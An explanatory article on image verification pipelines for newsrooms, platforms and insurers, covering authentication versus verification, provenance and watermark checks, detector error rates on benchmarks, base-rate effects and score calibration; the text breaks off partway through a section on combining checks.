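# Human-in-the-loop triage for image verification, with signed and logged decision records

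## What an image verification pipeline decides

An image verification pipeline is a series of automatic and human checks on a picture and the claims made about it. It produces a worded conclusion and a decision about what to do with the picture. News agencies, social media platforms, insurers and investigators run such pipelines because they receive more pictures than their staff could examine one by one. Software settles the easy cases, and people judge the uncertain or consequential ones. The sorting step is called triage, and engineers call the whole arrangement human-in-the-loop because a person keeps part of the decision. A careful operator also signs and logs a structured record of each decision, so that an outsider can later check who decided what and on which evidence.

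Generative AI has made image verification harder, mostly by changing the effort involved. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding the Line*, a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), that faking a picture is easy and getting easier, while checking one takes time. Once the public knows that any picture might be fake, people can also dismiss an inconvenient but genuine one as machine-made with almost no effort, an effect called the liar's dividend.

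### Four questions inside "is this image real?"

"Is this image real?" combines at least four questions: whether a machine generated the image, whether someone altered it, whether it shows what the caption claims, and what the organisation holding it should do with it. Each question needs different evidence, and the answers can conflict.

In October 2026, during riots in Paris and other French cities, an image spread on X of an elderly couple standing in their underwear among figures dressed in black. A French police officers' union shared it. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers reported for the Australian news agency AAP that the file carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI systems place in their output, and concluded that AI had generated the image. IBTimes UK's *Viral France Riots Image of Stripped Elderly Couple Flagged as AI*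 was more cautious, probably rightly, because the watermark showed that an AI system was involved in making the file but not how much of the scene it made. The outlet also treated the image separately from the reported robbery, which a fake picture doesn't disprove. A French television journalist, citing a police source, had reported that robbers left a couple of about 80 nearly naked near the Place de la République, but nobody had independently confirmed this.

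Alteration starts from a real photograph. Early in 2026 the White House shared a picture of a protester arrested in Minneapolis, with tears digitally added and her skin darkened (Poynter, 2026). A false caption requires no editing. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found old material with no connection to France among the supposed footage of riots there. A single image can also be both altered and falsely captioned. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined an image of a woman holding a "Refugees welcome here" sign, supposedly in front of a looted Paris store. Someone had used AI to alter a 2016 photograph taken in London.

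Accusations against a genuine picture divide in the same way. US senator Mitch McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after going into hospital when his office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility on 12 July 2026. Some social media users called it AI-generated, and others said it was an old picture from a hospital stay in 2023. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* describes a separate check for each rumour. Forensics experts examined the pixels, faces and lighting and found no sign of AI generation, and the reporters looked for copies from before 12 July and found none.

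That is good evidence, but not proof. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the authentic photograph with a fake picture of McConnell on life support that had circulated a few days earlier. An invisible watermark revealed the fake. On the authentic photograph, some tools found no trace of AI and others reported a low probability of it, but none could establish that the picture was genuine. A watermark can establish that AI was involved, but the lack of one proves very little because many fakes don't have one.

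An editor who knows where a picture came from, how it was edited and whether its caption is accurate must still decide what to do with it. An editor may publish an altered image to expose it. A satirical montage is altered but may deceive nobody. A picture that a president posts is news even if its origin remains uncertain. After Donald Trump posted a photograph purportedly showing the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, Meaghan Looram, the director of photography at the *New York Times*, wrote a column explaining how her team had assessed it. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* offers the column as an example for other newsrooms.

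### Authentication and verification

Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) divides the factual inquiry into authentication and verification. Authentication determines only where an item came from, while verification evaluates whether it depicts what it is said to depict. Whether an image was generated or altered is a question of authentication, and whether its caption is accurate is a question of verification. An image that passes one check may still fail the other.

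Schellmann and colleagues compare authentication to Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires evidence that an item is what its proponent claims it is. They illustrate the limits of authentication with a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator may show that the photograph is real and still not know whether the remnant came from an Iranian missile. *New York Times* journalists had to ask experts whether it did.

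The missile photograph leaves the question of verification open. A photograph can pass authentication and then fail verification. Suppose a reader sends a news desk a photograph of a burning bus, with a caption saying it was taken in the desk's city that morning.

Software runs the automated checks first. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. It looks for provenance data, which is signed information attached to the file about how it was made and edited. It also runs a detector, a model that scores images for signs of generation or alteration, and the picture gets a low score. Calibration turns that score into a probability that the picture is fake. The routing rule could let the software clear the picture at this point, but the desk wants to lead its site with it, and the rule sends every such picture to a person. An editor searches for earlier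 copies and finds the same bus in a three-year-old post from another country. She concludes with high confidence that the photograph is genuine and the caption is false, and notes that the photographer has not been reached. The desk drops the picture. The software then writes a decision record of what it and the editor examined, what they found and which rules they applied. It signs the record and enters it in an append-only log, which returns a receipt as proof of entry. Legal duties govern how long the desk keeps the file and who may see it. Months later an auditor retrieves the record, replays the steps in it and compares the results.

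A perfect detector would have made no difference to the bus, because nothing was wrong with the pixels.

### Who runs these pipelines, and what a mistake costs

Newsrooms tend to use "verification" for both halves of the work. The "visual verification" team at Reuters, for example, handles hundreds of photos and videos a day and might validate and publish a dozen of them (Reuters, 2026). These are round numbers from the agency's own explainer, which gives no error rate alongside them. The dozen is also not an estimate of how many items are genuine, since an agency will drop pictures it cannot confirm or has no use for.

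The Reuters team tries to find whoever took the picture, confirm their identity and, if possible, interview them. It reads the file's metadata, which may record the time, place and device. It compares the scene with weather reports, satellite and street-view imagery and other witnesses' pictures, and it can estimate the time of day from the direction of the shadows. Several AI detection tools scan every item, but Reuters calls them "not foolproof" and says the team sometimes cannot draw a firm conclusion from them. Few of the other steps give a certain answer either. For that reason, First Draft's *Visual Verification Guide* (2017), a checklist for journalists handling eyewitness photographs, graded its steps in traffic-light colours.

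For a news organisation, a mistake means a public correction and some loss of trust. On 17 October 2023 an explosion struck the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City. Bystanders' videos showed the fire and the dead and wounded, but not who was responsible. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* recounts that several newsrooms first cited a statement from Gaza's health ministry blaming an Israeli strike. Visual investigations followed, some of which contradicted one another, and newsrooms later published amendments and editors' notes. According to TheWrap's *How Gaza and the Oct. 7 Attacks Changed the Rules of War*, the *New York Times* acknowledged that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas. CNN judged a rocket launched from Gaza the most likely cause, but said it could not reach a definitive conclusion without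 physical evidence from the site. In Princeton's terms the problem was verification, and better tools for spotting fakes would have helped little.

Investigators outside the newsroom, such as the open-source research groups Bellingcat and Airwars, face a more serious version of the same risk. Their findings often assign responsibility for an attack, so an error can lead them to accuse the wrong party, and they rely almost entirely on their credibility.

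When a platform labels a manipulated video late, most of the harm remains, but a mistaken label wrongly accuses a user of deception. In June 2020, Twitter labelled a video in one of Trump's posts as manipulated after four million users had seen it. Schellmann and colleagues argue that such errors hurt platforms less than newsrooms, because platforms earn money from attention whether or not the content is true, and US law largely shields them from suits over what their users post. On this account, platforms act when advertisers or regulators press them.

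An insurer that accepts a doctored photograph of a dented car pays for damage that never happened. Rejecting a genuine photograph means withholding payment from an honest customer, and the insurer may have to defend the refusal.

### Ten thousand images a day

Every operator on this list can miss a fake or doubt a genuine picture, and the rates of these two errors must be kept separate. The invented news desk, for example, receives 10,000 images a day, far more than the hundreds of items at Reuters and too many for people to look at them all. The desk counts an image as fake if it is AI-generated or deceptively altered. It therefore counts the burning bus image as genuine and puts the false caption in a separate category.

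The desk's detector gives each image a score, a number that rises with the signs of generation or alteration. A score alone decides nothing. Journalists at the workshop behind *Holding the Line* complained that a 70% confidence rating that an image is not AI-generated doesn't help them, since they need to know whether they can treat the picture as authentic. The desk therefore sets a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores above it. Three quantities then determine what the flags are worth:

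- The base rate is the share of fakes among all images that arrive. Here it is 2%, or 200 fakes a day against 9,800 genuine images.
- Recall is the share of fakes that the check flags. Here it is 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of genuine images that the check wrongly flags. Here it is 5%.

All three values are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic. They give the following day's work:

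| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Genuine | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 flags, 160 are right. That is 24.6%, or about one in four, from a detector that catches four fakes in five and wrongly flags only one genuine image in twenty. The cause is the base rate. Genuine images outnumber fakes by 49 to 1, so a small percentage of them still swamps a large percentage of the fakes. In general:

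share of flags that are right = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

With the desk's figures, this is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or 0.246. If the base rate rose to 20%, as it might among pictures of a riot that has attracted many hoaxers, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 1,600 fakes and 400 genuine images, and four in five flags would be correct. To know how far to trust a flag, a buyer therefore needs the base rate in their own intake as well as the vendor's recall and false-positive rate.

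Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The detector classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 images correctly, or 94.7%. A program that cleared every image would be 98% accurate, even though it would detect nothing.

The 9,350 cleared images contain 40 fakes, about one in 234, or roughly 0.4%, compared with 2% before clearing. That may be good enough for pictures the desk will never use prominently, but hardly for a front page. The cleared images also include nearly all the genuine photographs with false captions, provided the detector treats them like other genuine photographs. Raising the threshold would flag fewer than 490 genuine images but let more than 40 fakes through, and lowering it would do the reverse. Only a better detector or another kind of evidence can reduce both errors at once.

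Because three in four flags are wrong, the desk can't reject pictures on a flag alone, but it can use the flags to choose which pictures to look at first. *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* (Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz, 2020) reports on workshops that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, held with around 40 specialists that May. It describes detectors as potentially useful to large platforms for deciding which items deserve human review, but too inaccurate to guide action on a particular item by themselves.

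Leibowicz and colleagues based part of their case on the detectors of the day, which did markedly worse on unfamiliar videos than on ones resembling their training data. Better models could in principle overturn that part. They also argued that a model that examines only pixels cannot replace a person's judgment of what a picture means in context, because an authentic image can mislead through its caption and a manipulated one can be obvious satire. That objection would stand even if the desk's detector caught every manipulated image and never flagged an authentic one.

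## The automated checks and how often they fail

Real detectors can perform far worse than the hypothetical one in the news desk example. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on fakes that had circulated online. The detector that caught the most fakes found two-thirds of them, but it also flagged half of the genuine photographs.

A pipeline can partly compensate for weak detectors by running several checks that rely on different kinds of evidence. It usually starts with fast checks that can settle a case, then runs slower, more ambiguous ones. Positive and negative results from the same check are rarely equally informative, so an operator has to know which conclusions each result supports.

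### Matching against known images

The first check compares the incoming file with pictures that the desk or its partners have already examined. The software computes the file's hash and looks it up in a database of earlier cases. A match means that this exact file has been examined before. If a messaging app has recompressed the picture, its hash is different and won't match, so operators also use a perceptual fingerprint, a short code computed from the coarse pattern of light and dark in a picture. The fingerprint stays almost the same when the picture is shrunk or compressed further. The software counts the positions at which two fingerprints differ and reports a match if the count is below a chosen limit.

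If a picture matches one in the database, the desk can reuse its earlier findings about the picture, but not about the caption, which may be new. No match means only that the database doesn't contain the picture.

Near matches are the main danger. A perceptual fingerprint discards fine detail, so an edited photograph may match the original and be given its clean record. Yu and colleagues' collection includes a photograph of a storefront that someone submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. Two parked vehicles had been edited out, and almost everything else was unchanged. An exact hash would tell the two versions apart, but a fingerprint with a loose matching threshold might not. It is safer to treat a near match as a reason to compare the two pictures side by side.

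### Validating provenance data

The software next looks for provenance data. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group formed in 2021. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard attaches a manifest, a signed list of statements about how it made or changed the file. The manifest contains a hash that ties it to the picture. A validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up who signed.

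A valid result shows that the manifest belongs to this file, that the signed content hasn't changed since signing, and that the signer made the listed statements. As TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains, it doesn't show that the statements are true, that nothing happened to the picture before the first signature, or that the signer deserves trust. For example, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) displays an AI-generated image whose credentials describe it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. A camera signature is still useful evidence, but it seems unwise to clear a front-page picture on that evidence alone.

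An invalid result means the file and its manifest no longer match. Someone may have tampered with the picture, or an editor may have run it through software that doesn't support the standard. Press photographers, for example, have long used Photo Mechanic to manage their pictures and metadata. Its maker was still developing C2PA support in February 2026 and had no release date, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). The company also complained that most cameras that sign photographs don't add a timestamp, which it considers crucial.

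Most pictures that reach a news desk probably have no manifest at all, and this shows very little. Signing cameras are arriving, but slowly:

- Canon launched a newsroom system in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, initially for two camera models. Reuters had helped to test it, according to Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*.
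- Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video. It adds a check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject.
- Apple announced a feature called Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. It signs the pixel data at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes it after more than a decade of arguing for such features, but sees unanswered questions.

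A reader who photographs a burning bus with an older phone has none of these.

Platforms use the standard mainly to label AI content. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok, which joined its steering committee in July, has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. TikTok reached that number by combining credentials with invisible watermarks and creators' own labels, so we can't tell from the total how many items had a manifest.

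Provenance data can also cast doubt on a genuine picture. Phones routinely merge several exposures, reduce noise and sharpen detail, often with AI models. Root.cz's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, a Czech article on photo labels, describes an ordinary concert snapshot that gets an "AI info" tag for this reason. The snapshot is an illustration, not a documented case, but it shows why it is useful to check which step a manifest attributes to AI before counting a picture as fake.

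### Looking for a watermark

A watermark is part of the pixels, so it can remain after a platform strips out the manifest. Google DeepMind developed both SynthID, the watermark in the AI-generated picture of the couple in Paris, and its detector. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, the detector is designed to find the watermark even after someone has cropped, compressed, filtered or screenshotted the picture, but this is not a measured success rate.

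Google opened the detector to the public worldwide on 7 October 2026. It recognises output from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia models. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple's models will follow "soon". The detector can also indicate which regions of a partly edited image contain the mark (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*). Google counts more than 180 billion marked items (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*). This count measures how widely companies use the watermark and doesn't help estimate how often the detector errs.

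As the McConnell pictures showed, a watermark is strong evidence of AI involvement, but its absence proves little. If 80 of the desk's 200 daily fakes come from participating generators, and the detector finds all 80 with no false alarms, then every picture with a watermark is a fake. The 9,920 pictures without one would still include 120 fakes, or 1.2%, compared with 2% before the check.

A watermark also doesn't mean that the whole scene is invented. One picture in Yu and colleagues' collection shows an arrival at a hospital. The post disclosed that the picture was AI-enhanced, and a fact-checker separately reported a watermark.

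### Metadata and compression

The fourth check reads the file's metadata, including the name of any editing program, and the image's dimensions and compression settings. Some tools also map how compression varies across the picture, because a pasted region may have a different compression history from its surroundings. The output is a list of facts and oddities to compare with the claim.

Metadata can provide strong leads, such as a capture date three years before the supposed event or the name of an AI program in the software field. But these are only leads, because metadata is usually unsigned and can be wrong. Missing metadata is even weaker evidence, since many platforms remove it from every upload.

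File properties can seem far more informative than they are. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) examined Chameleon, a collection that researchers use to test detectors on web images. All 14,863 of its real photographs are exactly 500 pixels wide, and only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A rule based on width alone would catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms, but it would be useless at a news desk because the pattern probably reflects how somebody saved the photographs for the collection. Pandey removed this difference by giving the generated images the same dimensions as the real ones.

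Compression gave almost no indication of whether an image was fake, even in the original Chameleon files. In Pandey's test, file format and compression settings alone scored 0.535 at ranking fakes above photographs, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When most pictures have gone through similar web compression, this check mainly shows how someone last saved the file.

### Trained detectors and damaged files

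To build a detector, researchers train a neural network on many images labelled as real or generated. A flag is a reason to look more closely. A low score means the network didn't find the patterns it learned, but it doesn't show that the picture is genuine.

Those patterns can be very specific. Many generators build a picture in compressed form and use a component called an autoencoder to turn it into pixels. Putting the finished picture through the same autoencoder again hardly changes it, but a real photograph changes more. Pandey used this difference to look for pictures from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. The method caught 94–100% of them with exactly the right autoencoder, but 7–42% with a near-identical version. For one of the four generators, Pandey identified the right autoencoder only after the first choice had failed.

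Ordinary online sharing damages such traces, but how much this affects a detector depends a good deal on its design. Resizing a picture to three-quarters of its size and saving it again as a JPEG lowered the recall of Pandey's two trained detectors by 19 and 22.5 percentage points. In the same experiment, the recall of SimLBR, which relies more on the broad content of a picture, stayed between 87% and 92% through all the processing steps.

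Detectors also become less accurate as an image goes through more changes. *GlobalForge* (2026) reports how 12 existing detectors and a new one performed after one to five successive changes, such as compression, resizing and blurring. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes correctly flagged and the share of genuine images correctly accepted. Guessing gives 50%. DDA, one of the better existing detectors, fell from 84.8% on clean images to 68.6% after five changes. The new detector, built to rely on the overall structure of a picture, fell from 87.8% to 79.5%.

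*HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme figures for images that had gone through repeated platform compression, re-encoding and user edits. The detector SAFE accepted 99.3% of the genuine photographs but caught only 0.3% of the fakes. AIDE caught 1.3%, FatFormer 4.1% and UnivFD 6.9%, and all three accepted more than 95% of the genuine photographs. Because these detectors cleared almost everything, an operator who tracked only complaints about false alarms would have thought they were working well.

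Wu and colleagues argue that repeated processing degraded the traces, but this may be only part of the explanation. They couldn't test undamaged versions of the same pictures because those aren't public. In *GlobalForge*, the same four detectors scored only 50–64% on clean images, even after retraining on common data, so they were weak even without compression.

HEDGE itself did much better. It combines five models that differ in training data, image resolution and underlying network, and its developers trained them partly on deliberately damaged images. On the same heavily processed set, it caught 87.8% of the fakes and accepted 98.7% of the photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. So repeated compression doesn't destroy all the evidence, at least for whole-image fakes like those in the test. On a collection with many local edits, HEDGE scored 82.1%. On competition images, its F1 score,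 which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 94.0 on clean pictures to 80.9 on distorted ones. Some of its best results come from collections that share sources with its training data, although the heavily processed set isn't one of them.

False alarms on damaged but genuine photographs vary just as widely. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, HEDGE wrongly flagged 1.3% of them, a detector called REM 14.7% and DDA 20.7%. Pandey tested AEROBLADE, a training-free method based on the autoencoder effect, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. When Pandey slightly blurred genuine photographs and saved them again, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of them in one collection and 23–25% in two others. SimLBR flagged 4–8%. For Pandey's own trained detectors, just saving genuine photographs again at a lower JPEG quality raised false alarms from 5% to between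 14.9% and 18.6%.

At the news desk, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% would increase the number of wrongly flagged photographs from 490 to 1,470 a day. If recall stayed at 80%, about one flag in ten would be right, instead of one in four. A vendor's false-positive rate for clean files is therefore of little use to a desk that mostly receives screenshots and forwarded copies.

### General multimodal models and the WildAIGC-Bench test

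A general multimodal model, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT, takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. It can use general knowledge about the world as well as the pixels. When Yu and colleagues tested a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, the model Kimi correctly rejected it, partly because the real sign hadn't burned in the January 2025 wildfires. GPT accepted the picture, citing the convincing firelight and terrain. Both explanations were fluent, so a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct result.

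WildAIGC-Bench (October 2026) covers these models as well as conventional detectors. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news stories, fact-checks and social media posts, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Language models searched for candidates and drafted the labels, and human reviewers checked every label against evidence about that image. For the AI images, they accepted a creator's admission, a comparison with the original photograph, a visible generator mark or a published investigation. Photographers' credits and editorial or archive records support the labels on the genuine photographs. The reviewers excluded doubtful cases and didn't use any detector to choose the images, because that would have favoured images the detector could already identify. A few of the AI images, including some from fashion advertising, never deceived anyone because their makers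 disclosed how they were made.

The 24 configurations belong to three families. Visual detectors output only a score. Forensic multimodal models are models that researchers have adapted to detect fakes and, in many cases, to explain their answers. General multimodal models had no special preparation beyond a written prompt. The averages were:

| Family | Configurations | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
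|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Forensic multimodal models | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General multimodal models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with a balanced accuracy of 79.2%. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Kimi K3 followed with 77.1%. The general models might have scored higher with more step-by-step reasoning, which Yu and colleagues switched off or set to low where they could.

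All ten visual detectors did worse here than on older test collections. One that averaged 95.0% on eight of those collections scored 60.6% here. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the detectors were also worse at ranking fakes above photographs.

Some of the general models' lead came from text around the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the post as it circulated and a crop of the image alone. Cropping raised average recall by 5.0 points for visual detectors and 4.6 for forensic models, but lowered it by 12.8 for general models. The general models' largest loss, 44.8 points, was on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's logo, and text describing the claim. Where cropping removed neither, their recall rose slightly. A desk might therefore give visual detectors the cropped picture and general models the entire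 post, although nobody has tested that arrangement in a working pipeline.

The detectors also tended to miss the same images. For 222 of the 600 fakes (37%), at least three-quarters of the 24 configurations classified the image as real. For 96 of these, at least three-quarters of the configurations in each detector family did so, and every configuration missed the same eight fakes. Agreement among several detectors is much weaker evidence than it looks if they tend to miss the same fakes.

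Detectors often miss small edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and they counted a pair as correct only if a detector flagged the edit and accepted the original. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most configurations accepted both pictures. Gemini got the most pairs right, with eight. None of the 24 configurations got the storefront right. Detectors also missed wholly invented scenes. Sixteen of the 24 configurations accepted an aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica, in which the fact-checking organisation Full Fact had confirmed a SynthID watermark. A pipeline with a watermark check would have had strong evidence that the image was AI-generated.

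Combining detectors catches some fakes that a single detector misses. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all the visual detectors missed, while B-Free, a visual detector, caught 79 that Gemini missed. The simplest combination flags a picture if either of two detectors does. For pairs of one visual detector and one general model, this typically raised recall by 9.4 points and the false positive rate by 9.0 points compared with the general model alone. Because genuine pictures far outnumber fakes at the desk, this would mean about 19 more fakes caught each day and about 880 more genuine pictures wrongly flagged.

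With Gemini's rates from this test, the desk would catch 120 of its 200 daily fakes and wrongly flag about 154 photographs. With the average visual detector, it would catch 55 and wrongly flag about 1,137, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. The desk's real rates could be better or worse. WildAIGC-Bench contains only fakes that left enough evidence for somebody to expose them, and 131 of the 600 come from one fact-checking site, Lead Stories. Some models may also have been trained on the images or the fact-checks, which would inflate their results.

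### Reverse image search

The last check uses information from outside the file. The software submits the picture to one or more search engines, which return similar pictures and the pages where they appeared. It can collect the results automatically, but a person usually has to decide whether a result shows the same scene and whether its date is reliable. This is why an editor, not the software, traced the picture of the burning bus to a three-year-old post.

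A search can expose a false caption, as it did with the bus, and it can also find the original of an edited photograph. Someone had added luxury clothing and logos to a press photograph of Australian ministers, and 22 of Yu and colleagues' 24 configurations accepted the edited version. Comparing it with the original made the changes obvious.

WildAIGC-Bench can't show how often searches for earlier copies succeed, because it includes only edits for which someone found the original or other proof. Finding no earlier copy is weak evidence either way. New photographs and new fakes have no earlier copies, and search engines don't index private chats or much of social media. Finding an earlier copy doesn't show that a picture is genuine, since old fakes also circulate.

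The results of all seven checks are easier to compare side by side:

| Check | A positive result supports | A negative result supports | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-image matching | The desk has examined this picture, or one very like it, before | Only that the database doesn't contain it | An edited picture matches its original |
| C2PA validation | The signer made these statements, and the signed content hasn't changed since | No manifest: very little. Broken manifest: something changed after signing | False statements under a valid signature; credentials lost in ordinary editing |
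| Watermark detection | An AI tool worked on the picture | Very little, because many generators don't use the watermark | Says little about how much AI changed |
| Metadata and compression analysis | A lead on the device, date or editing software | Very little, because platforms strip metadata | Describes how someone saved the file, not how the picture began |
| Trained detector | A reason to look more closely | A weak indication that the picture is genuine | Misses local edits and unfamiliar generators; unreliable on recompressed files |
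| General multimodal model | A conflict with known facts, or visible oddities worth checking | A weak indication that the picture is genuine | Accepts plausible scenes; depends partly on surrounding text |
| Reverse image search | The picture is older than claimed, or an original exists for comparison | Little, because new fakes have no history either | Incomplete indexes and unreliable dates |

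## Turning detector scores into probabilities

To turn a detector's score into a probability, a news desk has to measure what share of its own pictures with that score are fake. A typical detector computes a number called a logit, which can take any positive or negative value, and a fixed formula converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Training raises the logits of fakes and lowers those of genuine photographs. On pictures that resemble the training images, the score may come close to the actual share of fakes. A news desk receives different pictures, usually with far fewer fakes among them, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that a picture is fake.

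### Measuring calibration

The basic tool is the reliability diagram. It sorts labelled images from outside the detector's training set into bins by score, then plots the share of fakes in each bin against the bin's average score. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. For example, if 200 test images score between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85, and 120 of them (60%) are fake, the point lies 25 percentage points below the diagonal because the scores in that bin are too high.

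Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (images in the bin ÷ all images) × |share of fakes − average score|

The bin in the example adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the ECE. Some researchers instead sort images by the detector's confidence in its answer, whether that answer is "real" or "fake", so ECE figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

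A detector can have a low ECE without separating fakes from genuine images. If 2% of the desk's pictures are fake, a program that gave every picture a 2% probability would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score also measures separation. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine image, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the picture is fake and 0.81 if it is genuine. The 2% program would score 0.0196, which sounds excellent, so the desk should check whether a detector scores lower than that.

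ECE also depends on how the software fills the bins. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) corrects a binning error in an earlier version of the same work. Some calibration methods give many images the same probability. If the data file is ordered by label, the software can put the tied genuine images in some bins and the tied fakes in others, which makes every bin look badly calibrated. One set of predictions with a true error of 0.008 had a measured ECE of 0.268. Breaking the ties at random fixes the problem.

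### Temperature scaling

The simplest common correction, temperature scaling, adjusts all the scores with a single number:

1. Collect labelled images that the detector didn't see in training, and record its logit z for each.
2. Pick a positive number τ, the temperature, and compute a new probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/τ)) for each image.
3. Work out the average penalty, which is −ln p for a fake and −ln(1 − p) for a genuine image. Confident mistakes cost the most.
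4. Search for the τ with the lowest penalty, then apply it unchanged to new images.

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a logit of about 2.2. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so they become 3 to 1 and the score drops to 0.75. A temperature below 1 makes scores more extreme.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves one across 0.5, so it can't do much for a detector that scores everything too low. Platt scaling also fits an offset, which shifts all the logits up or down. This matters because, in Biswas's tests, the gap between the average score and the actual share of fakes typically accounted for 78% of the calibration error. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and needs more data.

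A correction can also make calibration worse. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gardoș (2026) trained two networks on 4,000 political images, half of them fake. On test images from familiar generators, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.067 to 0.148 for one network and from 0.138 to 0.255 for the other. It also roughly doubled the penalty that the fitting is supposed to minimise. A temperature of 1 leaves every score unchanged, so a properly fitted temperature should rarely do this much harm on similar images. A mistake in the fitting therefore seems more likely than a flaw in the method. In either case, an operator should test a new calibrator on a second set of labelled images before using it.

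### Correcting for the base rate

A calibrator fitted on equal numbers of real and fake images gives probabilities for a world in which half of all images are fake. Bayes' rule converts them. For a picture with score s:

P(fake | s) = P(s | fake) × P(fake) ÷ P(s)

The same equation holds for a genuine picture. Dividing one by the other removes P(s):

P(fake | s) ÷ P(genuine | s) = [P(fake) ÷ P(genuine)] × [P(s | fake) ÷ P(s | genuine)]

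The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the score is among fakes than among genuine images. With equal numbers of each, the prior odds are 1, so a calibrated output of 90% implies a likelihood ratio of 9. At the desk, 2% of images are fake, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. The posterior odds are then 9 to 49, and the probability that the image is fake is 9 ÷ 58, or about 15.5%.

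| Output calibrated on equal numbers | Likelihood ratio | Probability if 2% are fake | Probability if 20% are fake |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 15.5% | 69.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 66.9% | 96.1% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 95.3% | 99.6% |

If the calibration images weren't evenly split between real and fake, the desk first divides the output odds by the odds of a fake in that collection. In Biswas's evaluation data, for example, 83% of the images were fake. If a detector were calibrated on such a collection, an output of 90% would imply a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and a probability of 3.6% at the desk.

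The conversion assumes that only the proportion of fakes has changed, and that fake and genuine images each get the same spread of scores as before. A new generator or compression setting can break that assumption.

The desk also has to know its base rate, which it can estimate by having people check a random sample of arriving images. If they find 10 fakes among 500, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Over that range, the probability that an image with a 90% output is fake goes from 9% to 25%.

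### Combining several checks

Likelihood ratios from different checks multiply if the checks err independently, meaning that a flag from one check makes a flag from the other no more likely, both among fakes and among genuine images.

Suppose the desk adds a second detector that also catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. Each detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. If both flag a picture, multiplying the two ratios gives 256, and the probability that the picture is fake rises from 24.6% with one flag to 84% with two.

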